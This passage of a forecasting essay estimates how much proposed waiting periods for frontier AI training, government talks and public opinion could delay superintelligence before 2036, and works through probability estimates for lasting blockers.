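Delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI as a whole by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

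Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law should require something similar for every leading company, with an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
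|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. They also come from the model that did not predict METR's November estimate, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even delays several times longer would hardly affect the chance of superintelligence by 2036, except for someone who expects it to arrive right at the end of the period.

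The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimate is lower, presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

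Amodei doesn't intend these measures to stop AI. He considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

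His organisation has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can't prevent it, so they accept much of the argument that superintelligence will come eventually, but they think governments could choose to delay it past 2036.

### Governments and public opinion

A halt lasting until 2036 would need more support than two companies can give it. Some of that support exists in principle. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that, after an open letter from employees of leading laboratories, OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI development at some point. These statements don't commit anyone to a date or a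 limit. Karpf also points out that Anthropic currently leads the race it proposes to pace, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details; China said AI should remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). A hotline might help after an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone trains a model. The West Point officers' objection still applies until the two countries agree on limits and a way to verify them.

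The American public would probably accept a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults thought progress was too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. The survey reported by Sandle found that many AI researchers want a slowdown too. But wanting slower progress isn't the same as wanting it to stop for ten years, and people who think AI is moving too fast may still care more about prices or jobs when they vote.

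Grace argues that opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in early 2020. A serious accident could change opinion about AI just as quickly. The chance of a long halt therefore depends less on the modest measures of 2026 than on events nobody can foresee, and 10% and 25% are both defensible guesses. Using 25% instead of 10% in the original calculation would lower the chance of avoiding all three blockers from 40% to 34%.

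### From "not never" to "by 2036"

Only a permanent blocker would prevent superintelligence for ever, but one lasting ten years would be enough to prevent it by 2036. Suppose the three blockers are as likely as before, and that a technical plateau or a shortage of inputs has a 10% chance of being permanent if it occurs, and a deliberate halt 20%. The chance of avoiding a permanent blocker is then 0.96 × 0.975 × 0.98, or about 92%, while the chance of avoiding any blocker by 2036 is still 40%. If progress without a blocker has a 30% chance of producing superintelligence by 2036, someone who accepts these estimates should put the overall chance by that date at about 12%.

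The 92% figure is too high as an estimate of the chance that superintelligence will ever exist, because it leaves out obstacles that first appear after 2036 and the possibility that progress continues forever but levels off below that point. But putting that chance near zero requires believing in a permanent obstacle, and none of the evidence about chips, money, past slumps or politics suggests one. A proof that machines can't exceed human ability would establish such an obstacle, but nobody has produced one.

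Grace warns against the opposite mistake, made by people who reason that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". A forecast for 2036 depends on how long any delay lasts. Chalmers argues that sceptics should say which obstacle they expect, and that proponents should give reasons to think it won't arise. For a dated forecast, proponents also have to show that AI is improving fast enough to reach superintelligence by that date. They need evidence about speed, such as time horizons and the effect of AI on research, which the argument about a complete stop doesn't provide.
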